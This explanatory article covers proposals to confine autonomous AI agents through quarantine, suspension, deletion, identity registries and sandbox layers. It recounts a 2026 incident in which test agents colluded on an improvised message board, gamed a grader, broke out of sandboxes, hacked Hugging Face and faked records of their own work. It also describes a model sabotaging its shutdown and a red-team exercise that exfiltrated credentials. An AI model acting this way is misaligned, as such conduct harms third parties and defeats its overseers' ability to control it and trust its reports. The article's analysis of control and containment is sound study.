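# Agent prisons: proposals to confine autonomous AI agents by law and by technical means

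## What it means to confine an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. "Agent prison" is an informal label, with no fixed legal or technical meaning, for the idea that somebody should be able to hold an agent that does serious harm, roughly as a state holds a person. Concrete proposals include quarantine, suspension, blacklisting and off-switches, and they differ a good deal over what to do to the agent and who should do it. They all involve confinement, which is an imposed limit on where an agent runs or what it can reach.

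What it means to confine an AI agent became a practical question in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Readers need to know what an agent consists of to understand the break-in and what a prison could have done about it.

### What there is to lock up

A prison confines a person's body, which can be in only one place at a time, but the closest things an AI agent has to a body can be in several places at once.

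The most basic part of an agent is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a file, and copying the file leaves the original in place. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A running copy with its own task and memory is called an instance, and one set of weights can drive thousands of instances at once. As an instance works, it accumulates state, such as notes, files, passwords, and a record of what it has tried. State can outlast the instance that produced it, and a different instance can use it to continue the work. The newsletter AI Frontiers contrasts people, who mostly keep one identity for life, with agents, which can split into separate versions, exist as identical copies, or merge with other agents.

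A model by itself only produces output such as text. Surrounding software turns that output into action by giving a running instance of the model tools, such as a command line, a browser or an account with a payment service. The system often uses two sets of computers. One set holds the weights and does the heavy calculation. The other executes the model's commands, and developers commonly make it a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. An agent can get out of its sandbox while the weights stay where they were, so a report that an AI "escaped" doesn't necessarily mean that its weights went anywhere.

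An operator can restrict each part of an agent in some way: stop an instance, freeze or wipe its state, cancel its accounts, move the weights into restricted storage, or unplug the machines. Each measure leaves something unrestricted. If an operator stops one instance, the same weights can still be used to start another. Locking up the weights does not disable a stolen password that the agent has already posted somewhere, and it may achieve nothing if a second copy of the weights exists.

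### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Two detailed accounts of the July events appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

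The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent gets a target program and must exploit one particular weakness to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes that were supposed to have no route to the internet, and it disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The only opening was that agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, which they all shared.

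Some of the tasks were very hard or had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks found that it could create folders in the package store and that other agents could read the folder names. It created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting messages this way. By 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

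Within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving anything. Submitting them would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader did not check how flags were obtained. But agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any flag obtained the wrong way. They therefore put a lot of effort over the following days into getting past that check.

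That search led to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents looked there for records of other test runs that might reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents used the credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to break into its systems. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. According to OpenAI, they executed code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of others, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrative access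 across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents were stopped in stages. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, went silent at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, but could not identify it. On 13 July Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. Others continued to operate inside OpenAI, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A security alert that day triggered an investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, shared information with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same intruder.

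OpenAI reported that every workload on that family of research models was shut down by 23 July, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. On 29 July staff shut down one more saved version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. There had been signs of trouble before July. Agents had been leaving one another notes in the package store since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

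Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had together achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, and that agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. They also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's own actions, and every case they saw was a small trial. These findings deserve some caution because there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, and they said they could not rule out that it had deceived them. Their agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies.

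OpenAI named four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents. It said the test lacked protections it applies to its public products, and it called the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it "might be the last one we get". They disagree about the remedy. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on tighter isolation and monitoring, alongside further training. In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because more skilled agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes.

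Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that by September there had been congressional inquiries, calls for regulation from within the industry, and a disclosure by Anthropic, a rival developer, that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. Legislators have also proposed remedies, including a US bill that DW called the AI Kill Switch Act. Some researchers reject the usual description of these events. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that "going rogue" is the wrong term for a system that hacked after being asked to.

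### How far the agents got

The term "escape" is too broad to be much help in identifying what kind of confinement failed. Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types of event in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system. Breaking out is getting past the limits of the environment the agent is supposed to stay in. Full escape would put the agent beyond its developer's reach, running on machines the developer does not control. In insider infiltration, an AI system would subvert an organisation from within. Sourbut says the first two have already happened and the other two are hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

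The July agents broke out of their sandboxes and then into Hugging Face, but they did not fully escape, because the weights never left OpenAI's machines. The agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, but those programs only fetched commands and sent back results, while the model that wrote the commands was still at OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore end the incident by stopping its own computers, once it knew it had to. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would pose a different and harder problem. Self-sovereign agents would pose that problem, because they would pay for their own computing and run where no single owner can switch them off.

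### Four forms of confinement

Proposed measures take four forms, listed here from mildest to harshest based on how much the agent loses and how easily someone could restore what was lost. Each has an example from July, though the example of deletion is only partial.

Exclusion cuts an agent off from accounts, payments, tools or services while it may still be running. Hugging Face did this on 13 July when it revoked the stolen keys and asked Modal, a cloud company where the agents had taken over a customer's application, to shut them out too. Wijk and colleagues quote the reasoning of excluded agents, one of which mistook the refusals for an overloaded service and decided to wait. Exclusion requires no access to the agent and no help from its owner, so Hugging Face could act a week before anyone had established whose agents these were. But an excluded agent can still try elsewhere, and in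 July the activity inside OpenAI continued for another six days.

Quarantine is temporary isolation while somebody examines what the agent did. OpenAI wrote of "quarantining" the research model's weights. It moved the saved versions of that model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had been using them, and began changing the keys that protect them. The outside investigators could not question the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

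Suspension stops an agent but keeps its weights and state so that it can be restarted. OpenAI's halt of 25 July is an example. The company did not treat the halt as necessarily permanent for every model, and it decides on restarts one workload at a time, with monitoring and limits on network access. In this case the idle weights were also locked away in quarantine, but either measure can be used without the other. Investigators could keep a quarantined agent running in a sealed environment to watch it, while a suspended agent might sit on an ordinary server where anyone with a login could start it.

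Deletion destroys an agent's weights or its state so that it cannot be restarted. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes destroying the research model. The closest event came before the attack, on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the damaged package store with a fresh one and, as a side effect, erased every message that agents had left there. This removed only the agents' shared notes, and on 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages and rebuilt the board. OpenAI points out that the research model had undergone training during the weeks when the earlier board existed, so anything its weights had absorbed remained after the notes were erased. Deleting that model's weights would not have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

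Deletion also destroys evidence. A forum post from July 2026, *Should OpenAI’s rogue agent be punished?*, argues for a legal duty to keep an agent's transcripts and weights for forensic use, and for the injured party's right to interview the agent. The transcripts, at least, proved useful within weeks, since nearly everything the public knows about the agents' motives comes from them.

### What the confinement would be for

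Writers on criminal justice usually give four reasons for imprisoning people. Incapacitation prevents further harm by removing the offender's ability to cause it. Deterrence prevents harm by making the expected penalty outweigh the expected gain, for the offender and anyone else who is tempted. Retribution imposes a penalty because the offender deserves it, whether or not any good comes of it. Reform aims to make the offender less inclined to offend again after release.

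Only incapacitation applies to agents without further assumptions. To the extent that it works, it does so regardless of what goes on inside the agent, and each of the four forms achieves some of it. Deterrence requires an agent that foresees the penalty and treats it as something to avoid, and later instances need some way to learn what happened to earlier ones. The July agents did foresee one penalty, a failing grade for cheating, and many responded by researching how to falsify the evidence. Retribution presupposes that the agent can deserve blame, which is disputed. The counterpart of reform is retraining, but a developer can retrain a model without ever confining it. Retraining also changes the weights, which makes it unclear whether the result is still the same agent.

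States also confine people without punishing them. They hold some suspects before trial who might flee or commit a crime if released, and they isolate patients with certain infectious diseases who have done nothing wrong. Such preventive detention is justified by a present risk and ought to end when the risk does, whereas punishment requires a finding that a particular person did a particular wrong, and its severity is supposed to match the wrong. Because the justifications differ, whoever confines someone should have to produce different evidence for detention than for punishment, even if the physical confinement is the same.

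Everything that OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July was preventive. Nobody found an agent guilty of anything, and Hugging Face shut its intruders out without knowing what they were working for. The forum post proposes something closer to punishment, with a public example for "humans/agents/corporations" and an inquiry into the agent's intent and any mitigating circumstances. The difference between prevention and punishment matters most for deletion. If every copy of an agent is suspended and securely stored, it can do no further harm, so deleting it only guards against someone stealing or restarting it. That may be a strong reason to delete it if the storage is poor, but otherwise deletion has to be justified as a deterrent or as what the agent deserves.

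## Working out which agent to confine

Before anyone can confine an agent, they have to pick it out from others that may be almost identical. Which agents they should pick depends on whether the aim is to punish the AI that did the harm or to stop the AIs likely to do harm next, which could include thousands of copies that have done no harm so far.

It was hard to work out how many agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face and whose they were. People first believed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI had been affected too, and that it recognised the attackers as its own agents four days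 later.

Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the literature assumes there is a way to tell one language model from another but has no framework for doing so.

### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, examines the legal side of the problem in detail. It begins with an invented case set in 2030. A householder lets Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and consults a service built on GPT-7, while small, cheap agents built on the open-source model Qwen survey nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. An AI identifying itself as "Claude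 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised the connection, and nobody admits to having run it.

That story could contain one AI actor or dozens. Claude and its copies started out identical, but each had its own task and memory, so they might count as one agent or as eighteen. The GPT-7 and Qwen agents came from other companies but worked on the same job. Longer-lived agents raise a different problem, since an operator may replace their weights, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing of the original remains. A copy may also receive only some of its parent's memory. Inspecting the agents doesn't settle any of this, because nobody can reliably infer a model's goals from its weights, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

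Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin from thick identification. Thin identification connects an AI's act to the human best able to control the AI. Know-your-customer rules, which require banks to check who their clients are, similarly connect payments to people. Thick identification picks out the AI itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues use "goals" to mean a pattern of behaviour that tends to bring about some result, and do not claim that AIs feel anything.

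Even thin identification is difficult, partly because people have reasons to obstruct it. Criminals hide, and law-abiding users who might be sued would prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting another instance of an agent is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Some legal scholars think the law only needs to identify the human behind an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee but could not punish the employee. An AI's owner may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a conscientious owner cannot check every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating to it.

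Confining agents doesn't always require telling them apart. OpenAI could stop its agents in July without knowing which of them had done what, because it controlled all the machines they ran on. Telling agents apart matters when an owner wants to keep the harmless ones running, or when there is no owner to order them stopped.

The question of which agent to confine also arises whenever the aim is deterrence. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the only sanction that works is one that falls on both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should group agents by shared goals. If a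 hundred instances are pursuing one goal, confining one leaves ninety-nine that can finish the job. If the hundred have unrelated goals, confining all of them deters the offender no more than confining it alone.

Evidence on how real models treat their copies is slight. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, which sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But only o3 responded to the change from "yourself" to "the machine", and a small change of wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

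The July agents are a hard case for a boundary based on goals. By this test the attackers look much like a single agent, even though they ran on two different models. But OpenAI had started them on separate tasks, and they came to share a goal only through their message board. A list of agents drawn up on 7 July would have shown hundreds of individuals and been out of date by 11 July.

### A company as the unit

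Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, that identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. It would have a limited form of legal personhood, so it could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Their proposal doesn't involve inspecting agents to find shared goals.

An A-corp would act through a cryptographic key, a secret number that lets its holder sign instructions so that others can verify them. The company's human founders would give the master key to an AI manager, which could then issue narrower permissions, called tokens, to other AIs. In the paper's version of the home-network story, one instance may view the network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys that match its private ones. A bank receiving an instruction would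 check the signature and the permission against the registry, and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday.

This would make the human owner easy to find. An investigator would start from the signature on a harmful act, trace the token back to the master key, and look up the A-corp and its owner. The company could not defend itself by claiming that a subordinate AI had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with the company's credentials as the company's act.

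The argument that A-corps would also solve thick identification is more speculative. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own both. If a manager gave wide powers to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend the company's assets on its own goals, or break the law and cause the company to lose them in court. Managers would therefore have reason to share control only with AIs whose goals they share. Companies that misjudged this would run out of money and lose the computing power their AIs run on. On this argument, the surviving A-corps would be groups with fairly coherent goals, which is the sort of unit a penalty can influence.

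A court could confine an A-corp by restricting its registration, its assets and its ability to buy computing power. Everyone in the A-corp would then suffer for one member's wrong. This is less arbitrary than confining every instance that shares a set of weights, because the A-corp's manager decides whom to admit and can revoke a token at any time, whereas an instance has no say over which other instances share its weights.

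No one has yet tested these predictions with a real A-corp. Competition would eliminate badly run companies only after they had failed, and some of those failures would injure outsiders. The scheme also covers only AIs that act through an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure won't make every AI do so, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and a money launderer prefers an anonymous partner. They think the law should eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have.

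### Licence plates for agents

Other proposals would identify agents without creating a new kind of company. In July 2026 Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, joined a project to build a lasting identity system for agents (Constantin, *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). A month later Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, also called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that the government had no unified system across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

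Engineers still have to decide what an ID refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. She notes that standards writers have not always distinguished between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running instance of it. Blocking the software would stop every user's copy, while blocking an instance would stop only one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) reports that there is no deterministic way to tell one agent from thousands with the same structure. It proposes combining fingerprints of an agent's algorithm and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable. Identical copies would presumably have the same algorithmic fingerprint, so the cryptographic identity would have to tell them apart.

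One of the more concrete designs came out of a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. As Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it, an agent would first register with a third party, which would record the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for). The agent would then receive a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which works like a licence plate. A stranger who sees it learns nothing about the owner, but the registry can look the owner up. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user, so that two services can't match their records of that user.

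The registry would also hold an agent profile listing the models the agent uses, how they performed in evaluations, the agent's provider and principal, its permissions, and who granted them. The profile might also include a short description of the agent's goals. A business dealing with an agent could choose how much to check. It might ignore identity for a trivial request, but for a riskier one it could confirm that an identifier exists or ask for particular items from the profile. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive data in escrow and release all or part of it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm.

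These protections make tracing slower and confinement harder to coordinate. If one agent defrauds two shops, each shop may have a different identifier for it, and neither can tell that the same agent defrauded both until the registry links the identifiers. Flanagan's account explains why designers accept these drawbacks. Identifiers that let services link an agent's activities could also reveal that its user has a medical condition or is looking for a new job.

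Hadfield and colleagues say that any ID system must be able to track an agent's ancestry and permissions through splits, copies and mergers, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't say how to do this, and the method affects which agents get confined. Suppose a registered agent starts 50 copies of itself. If the copies all use the parent's identifier, a service that blocks the identifier shuts out all 51 because of what one did. If each copy registers separately, a service can block just the offender, but the registry has to issue 50 identifiers to agents that may be gone within seconds. When two agents merge, somebody has to decide whether the result inherits a block on either of them.

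An agent that never registers would keep running but lose access to services that required an ID. The design lets businesses choose whether to check an agent's ID, although Hadfield and colleagues suggest that activities such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or making biological materials could require one. An agent with no principal could not register, because registration ties an agent to its principal.

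Registration also wouldn't help much against an agent that pretends to be someone else. The July agents had working Hugging Face credentials, so they had no reason to present an agent ID. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent using a customer's own browser or app may be indistinguishable from the customer. He advises organisations to limit consequential actions, whoever requests them, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, and a way to undo what was done. These limits can reduce the damage, but they don't identify which agent to confine.

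### New credentials for a sanctioned agent

Identifying the right agent once may not be enough. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that systems for holding people accountable depend on "identity friction", the difficulty of changing one's identity. A person cannot easily acquire new fingerprints or a new set of relatives and colleagues, but an agent under sanction can potentially clone itself, obtain new credentials and carry on. They compare this to a phoenix company, a business that escapes its liabilities by closing down and reappearing under a new name.

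They conclude that institutions would have to create the missing friction, and sketch two approaches. The individualist approach gives each agent a permanent identifier, linked to a human operator if there is one. A registrar might demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. A sanctioned operator might be barred from creating new agents, or allowed to create them only on probation. The relational approach makes an agent's standing depend on its connections. To register, an agent would need a known creator, a supervisor willing to monitor it, and perhaps the acceptance of its peers. A clone would inherit its creator's bad reputation, and other agents would be less likely to vouch for it because they could face sanctions if it did harm.

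Developers constantly start new agents for ordinary reasons, and a probation period or a deposit would burden all of them to catch the few who are dodging a sanction. Leibo and colleagues also worry that agents might buy identities from people, so they favour credentials that nobody can transfer. Such credentials would prevent an outright sale, but a person could still register an agent without restricting what it does.

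Enforcement would depend heavily on the few, identifiable companies that supply the underlying models. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these companies could check an agent's credentials and consult a register of sanctions before serving it. This check fails when an agent runs on weights that anyone can download, because the agent can use the model without going through a supplier. The supplier then also has little control over changes to the model. Arbel and colleagues note that users have published a version of one of OpenAI's openly released models with most of its guardrails removed.

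### Three offenders among 10,000

If copying lets an agent escape a sanction, one response is to confine the copies too. Suppose that 25 operators each run 400 instances of the same model, and that three instances belonging to one operator break into other companies' networks. The authorities could confine those three, all 400 of that operator's instances, or all 10,000 instances of the model.

The other 9,997 instances have done no harm, but some may be risky, meaning that they would do something similar if left running. How many are risky depends on what caused the break-ins. If the offenders had all read a malicious web page that told them to attack, they may be the only risky ones. If the operator had given its agents reckless instructions, perhaps 60 of its 400 instances are risky, including the three offenders. If the fault lies in the weights, perhaps 2 per cent of all instances are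 risky, or 200, of which eight belong to this operator.

| Who is confined | Innocent instances stopped | Risky instances left running if a web page was to blame | Risky instances left running if the instructions were to blame | Risky instances left running if the weights were to blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 3 offenders | 0 | 0 | 57 | 197 |
| The operator's 400 instances | 397 | 0 | 0 | 192 |
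| All 10,000 instances | 9,997 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Confining the whole family always removes the risk, but it achieves more than the narrower measures only when the weights are at fault. Even then, confining 10,000 instances instead of 400 means stopping 9,408 more harmless instances to catch 192 more risky ones, or 49 for each. This is worthwhile only if an average risky instance would do more than 49 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. That might well be true of agents that break into hospital networks, but almost certainly not of agents that overspend on flights.

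The authorities would not know the cause on the first day, but the pattern of offences would give them a clue. If break-ins occurred at random among instances, all three would fall under a single operator only about once in 630 times. That suggests the cause is something particular to this operator. The weights could still be the cause, though, because this operator may simply be the only one whose agents do work that gives them a chance to break in. The July attack is similarly ambiguous because it took place during a hacking test, so nobody can infer from it how often the same models would attack someone during office work.

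The figures also apply only if nobody starts new instances. If the operator replaced the three offenders and kept the same reckless instructions, each replacement would have a 15 per cent chance of being risky. Confining individual instances therefore does little to reduce the risk unless somebody also fixes what made them risky.

OpenAI confined a whole model family in July when it shut down its research models. The shutdown caused little disruption because, as CyberScoop reported, only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the main model involved in the attack. Shutting down GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, would have cut off the public as well.

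Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, has suggested a much broader version of family-wide confinement for self-sovereign agents. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he proposes giving every agent a persistent ID, including agents with no human owner, so that institutions can shut criminal agents out of the legitimate economy while lawful ones go on trading. He considers tying the ID to the model or model family, so that a single criminal agent would get every self-sovereign instance of that model in the world blacklisted. Ball calls this "a kind of collective punishment". He offers it as a thought exercise and adds that the real threshold would probably have to be much higher than one offender. He considers it because he expects AI agents to be doing most AI research within a few years, and the threat of blacklisting would give them an incentive to align their successors well.

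If 500 of the 10,000 instances in the example were self-sovereign, including the three offenders, Ball's rule would blacklist all 500, although 497 are innocent. If the fault lies in the weights, 2 per cent of the other 9,500 instances are also risky, so 190 risky instances would keep working for their owners. Ball could correctly reply that courts can hold those owners responsible, but these instances are as dangerous as the ones he would exclude. If the fault lies elsewhere, such as in something only the three offenders had read, the rule would exclude 497 agents without improving safety.

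The rule also gives individual agents little incentive to obey the law. If about three in 500 agents offend each year at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the other 499 will offend, so an agent that obeys will almost certainly be blacklisted anyway. The story of the twins suggests an exception when all the instances share a goal, because a loss to the family is then a loss to each of them. Ball's own argument depends on a similar condition, that the agents doing AI research care what happens to later models.

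Raising the threshold, as Ball suggests, would help, but a fixed number of offenders would count against popular models. Under a limit of ten, a model with a million self-sovereign instances, one in 50,000 of which offends, would produce 20 offenders and be blacklisted. A model with 1,000 instances, one in 200 of which offends, would produce five and not be blacklisted, although each of its instances is 250 times as likely to offend. A threshold based on the rate of offending would be fairer, but calculating the rate requires knowing how many instances exist, which is impossible when agents are unregistered. Any threshold low enough to matter would also invite sabotage, because someone who wanted a rival's open-weight model blacklisted could download it and order a few instances to commit crimes.

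Ball's other option is to attach the ID to the individual instance. This spares innocent instances but does not solve the cloning problem. Leibo and colleagues' emphasis on lineage suggests a middle course of blacklisting an offender along with the copies it has made and any copies they make. If the three offenders had started 40 copies between them, the blacklist would cover 43 agents instead of 500. But investigators would need a record of which instance had started which, and an agent planning to evade a sanction would have a strong reason to copy itself without leaving one.

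## Building confinement that holds

Someone who has identified the right agent can confine it in two ways. Cold storage means suspending the agent and storing its weights and state as guarded files. A running cell means letting the agent keep running under restrictions, so that people can study it, retrain it or have it do limited work.

Only a running cell needs a sandbox, because an agent in cold storage is a file that does nothing until somebody runs it. The guards of cold storage only have to keep people and other agents away from the file, while those of a running cell also have to control what the agent does.

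### Cold storage

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. That makes cold storage cheap but also makes the weights easy to carry away. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* recommends encrypting unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and having several people approve sensitive actions, according to Blockport's summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Requiring several approvals matters because encryption protects the weights only while the key is secure. If one employee can use the key alone, a thief needs to bribe or fool only that employee.

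Software accounts need limits too, since an agent that takes over an automated account gets whatever access the account had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and that its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Slow connections also offer some protection, because they give defenders more time to notice data being copied out. If the storage system can send out no more than one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes at least 23 days.

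The custodian also has to find every copy. Researchers routinely copy weights between machines, and OpenAI's sweep in July missed one saved version for six days. Somebody has to cancel any passwords in the agent's state and preserve the rest of the state as evidence. On the day of storage, the custodian can publish a hash, a short number computed from the file, and anyone who recomputes it later can tell whether the file has changed.

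### The layers of a running cell

Writers on AI safety used to discuss running cells as "boxing". They mostly imagined a very intelligent system that could only exchange text with its keeper, and they worried that it would persuade the keeper to release it. The July agents had tools and could look for flaws in software, so they did not need to persuade anyone.

The innermost layer separates the programs an agent runs from the rest of the computer. A container gives those programs their own view of files and processes, but they share an operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program inside it has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine before it can touch the real one. Anthropic uses both, according to its May 2026 engineering article *How we contain Claude across products*. On the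 company's website, Claude runs code in a container that lasts for one session. In Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office workers, it runs code in a virtual machine where it can see only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

The next layer controls network traffic. The strictest rule allows none, and a looser one allows connections only to approved addresses. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave Cowork through an address the product needed to work. Its engineers now regard approving an address as permission to use everything available there, and they have narrowed the permission for that address.

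Network rules also help when the agent is following instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude malicious instructions, and Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect because the request came from Claude's own user. A rule blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the transfer however Claude interpreted the request.

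A third layer checks individual actions, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should be free to do. People are poor at this checking. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic built an automated alternative in which a second model judges each action, but it misses about 17 per cent of the cases in which Claude oversteps. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions, and that the final decision should be made by ordinary code that runs outside the model and gives the same answer every time. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes that decision on a separate computer from the agent and leaves no passwords where the agent runs.

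The fourth layer is a log that the agent cannot alter. An agent's own account of its actions is a bad substitute, because about 7 per cent of the July transcripts contained faked records. But strong isolation makes logging harder. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

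Finally, somebody needs to be able to halt the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every job running a model on the company's research computers. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if Control Room itself fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new safeguards, explains that the halt acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because those machines store an earlier permission for a short time before checking again. Halting the model prevents new commands, but it does not remove programs the agent has already left on other people's computers.

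### Permission checks that an agent cannot reach

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent may be able to change any control that runs inside its own software. The paper derives four properties that a permission check, such as one that limits a company's agent to paying invoices of up to £500, must have if it is to bind an agent that doesn't cooperate. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which makes the software they describe.

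The check must run as a separate program that the agent can consult but not modify. If the £500 limit were a line in the agent's own settings, the agent could change it to £5,000.

The agent must also have no way to act except through the check. In the example, the checking program holds the bank password and the agent does not. An agent that had the password could pay a £5,000 invoice without asking. Dobrin and Chmiel think this feature most sets their design apart, because in the three competing products they examined, the agent itself calls the check.

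A confinement system must refuse the agent's requests when something goes wrong. If the program that checks payments crashes or sends back a garbled reply, no payments go out, and if it isn't running, the agent cannot start. An electric lock that stays locked during a power cut works the same way.

Finally, the check must leave signed evidence that outsiders can verify. Every approved payment goes into a log signed with a key the checking program does not have. If someone took over the checking program and made it approve everything, an auditor could compare the log with the rules and find a £5,000 payment that should have been rejected.

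Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that none of these ideas is new to computer security. Each property fails without the others. They tested their version on an autonomous system that modifies its own components, with an adversary built to try to escape. The check blocked all 704 attempts to alter the safety-critical core, and it blocked another 300 modifications after the operator used the kill switch. These results are encouraging, but they reveal little about how the design would hold up against a leading model searching for unknown flaws. The design also depends on the surrounding computers and networks being secure, and the July agents escaped through a flaw in a supporting service.

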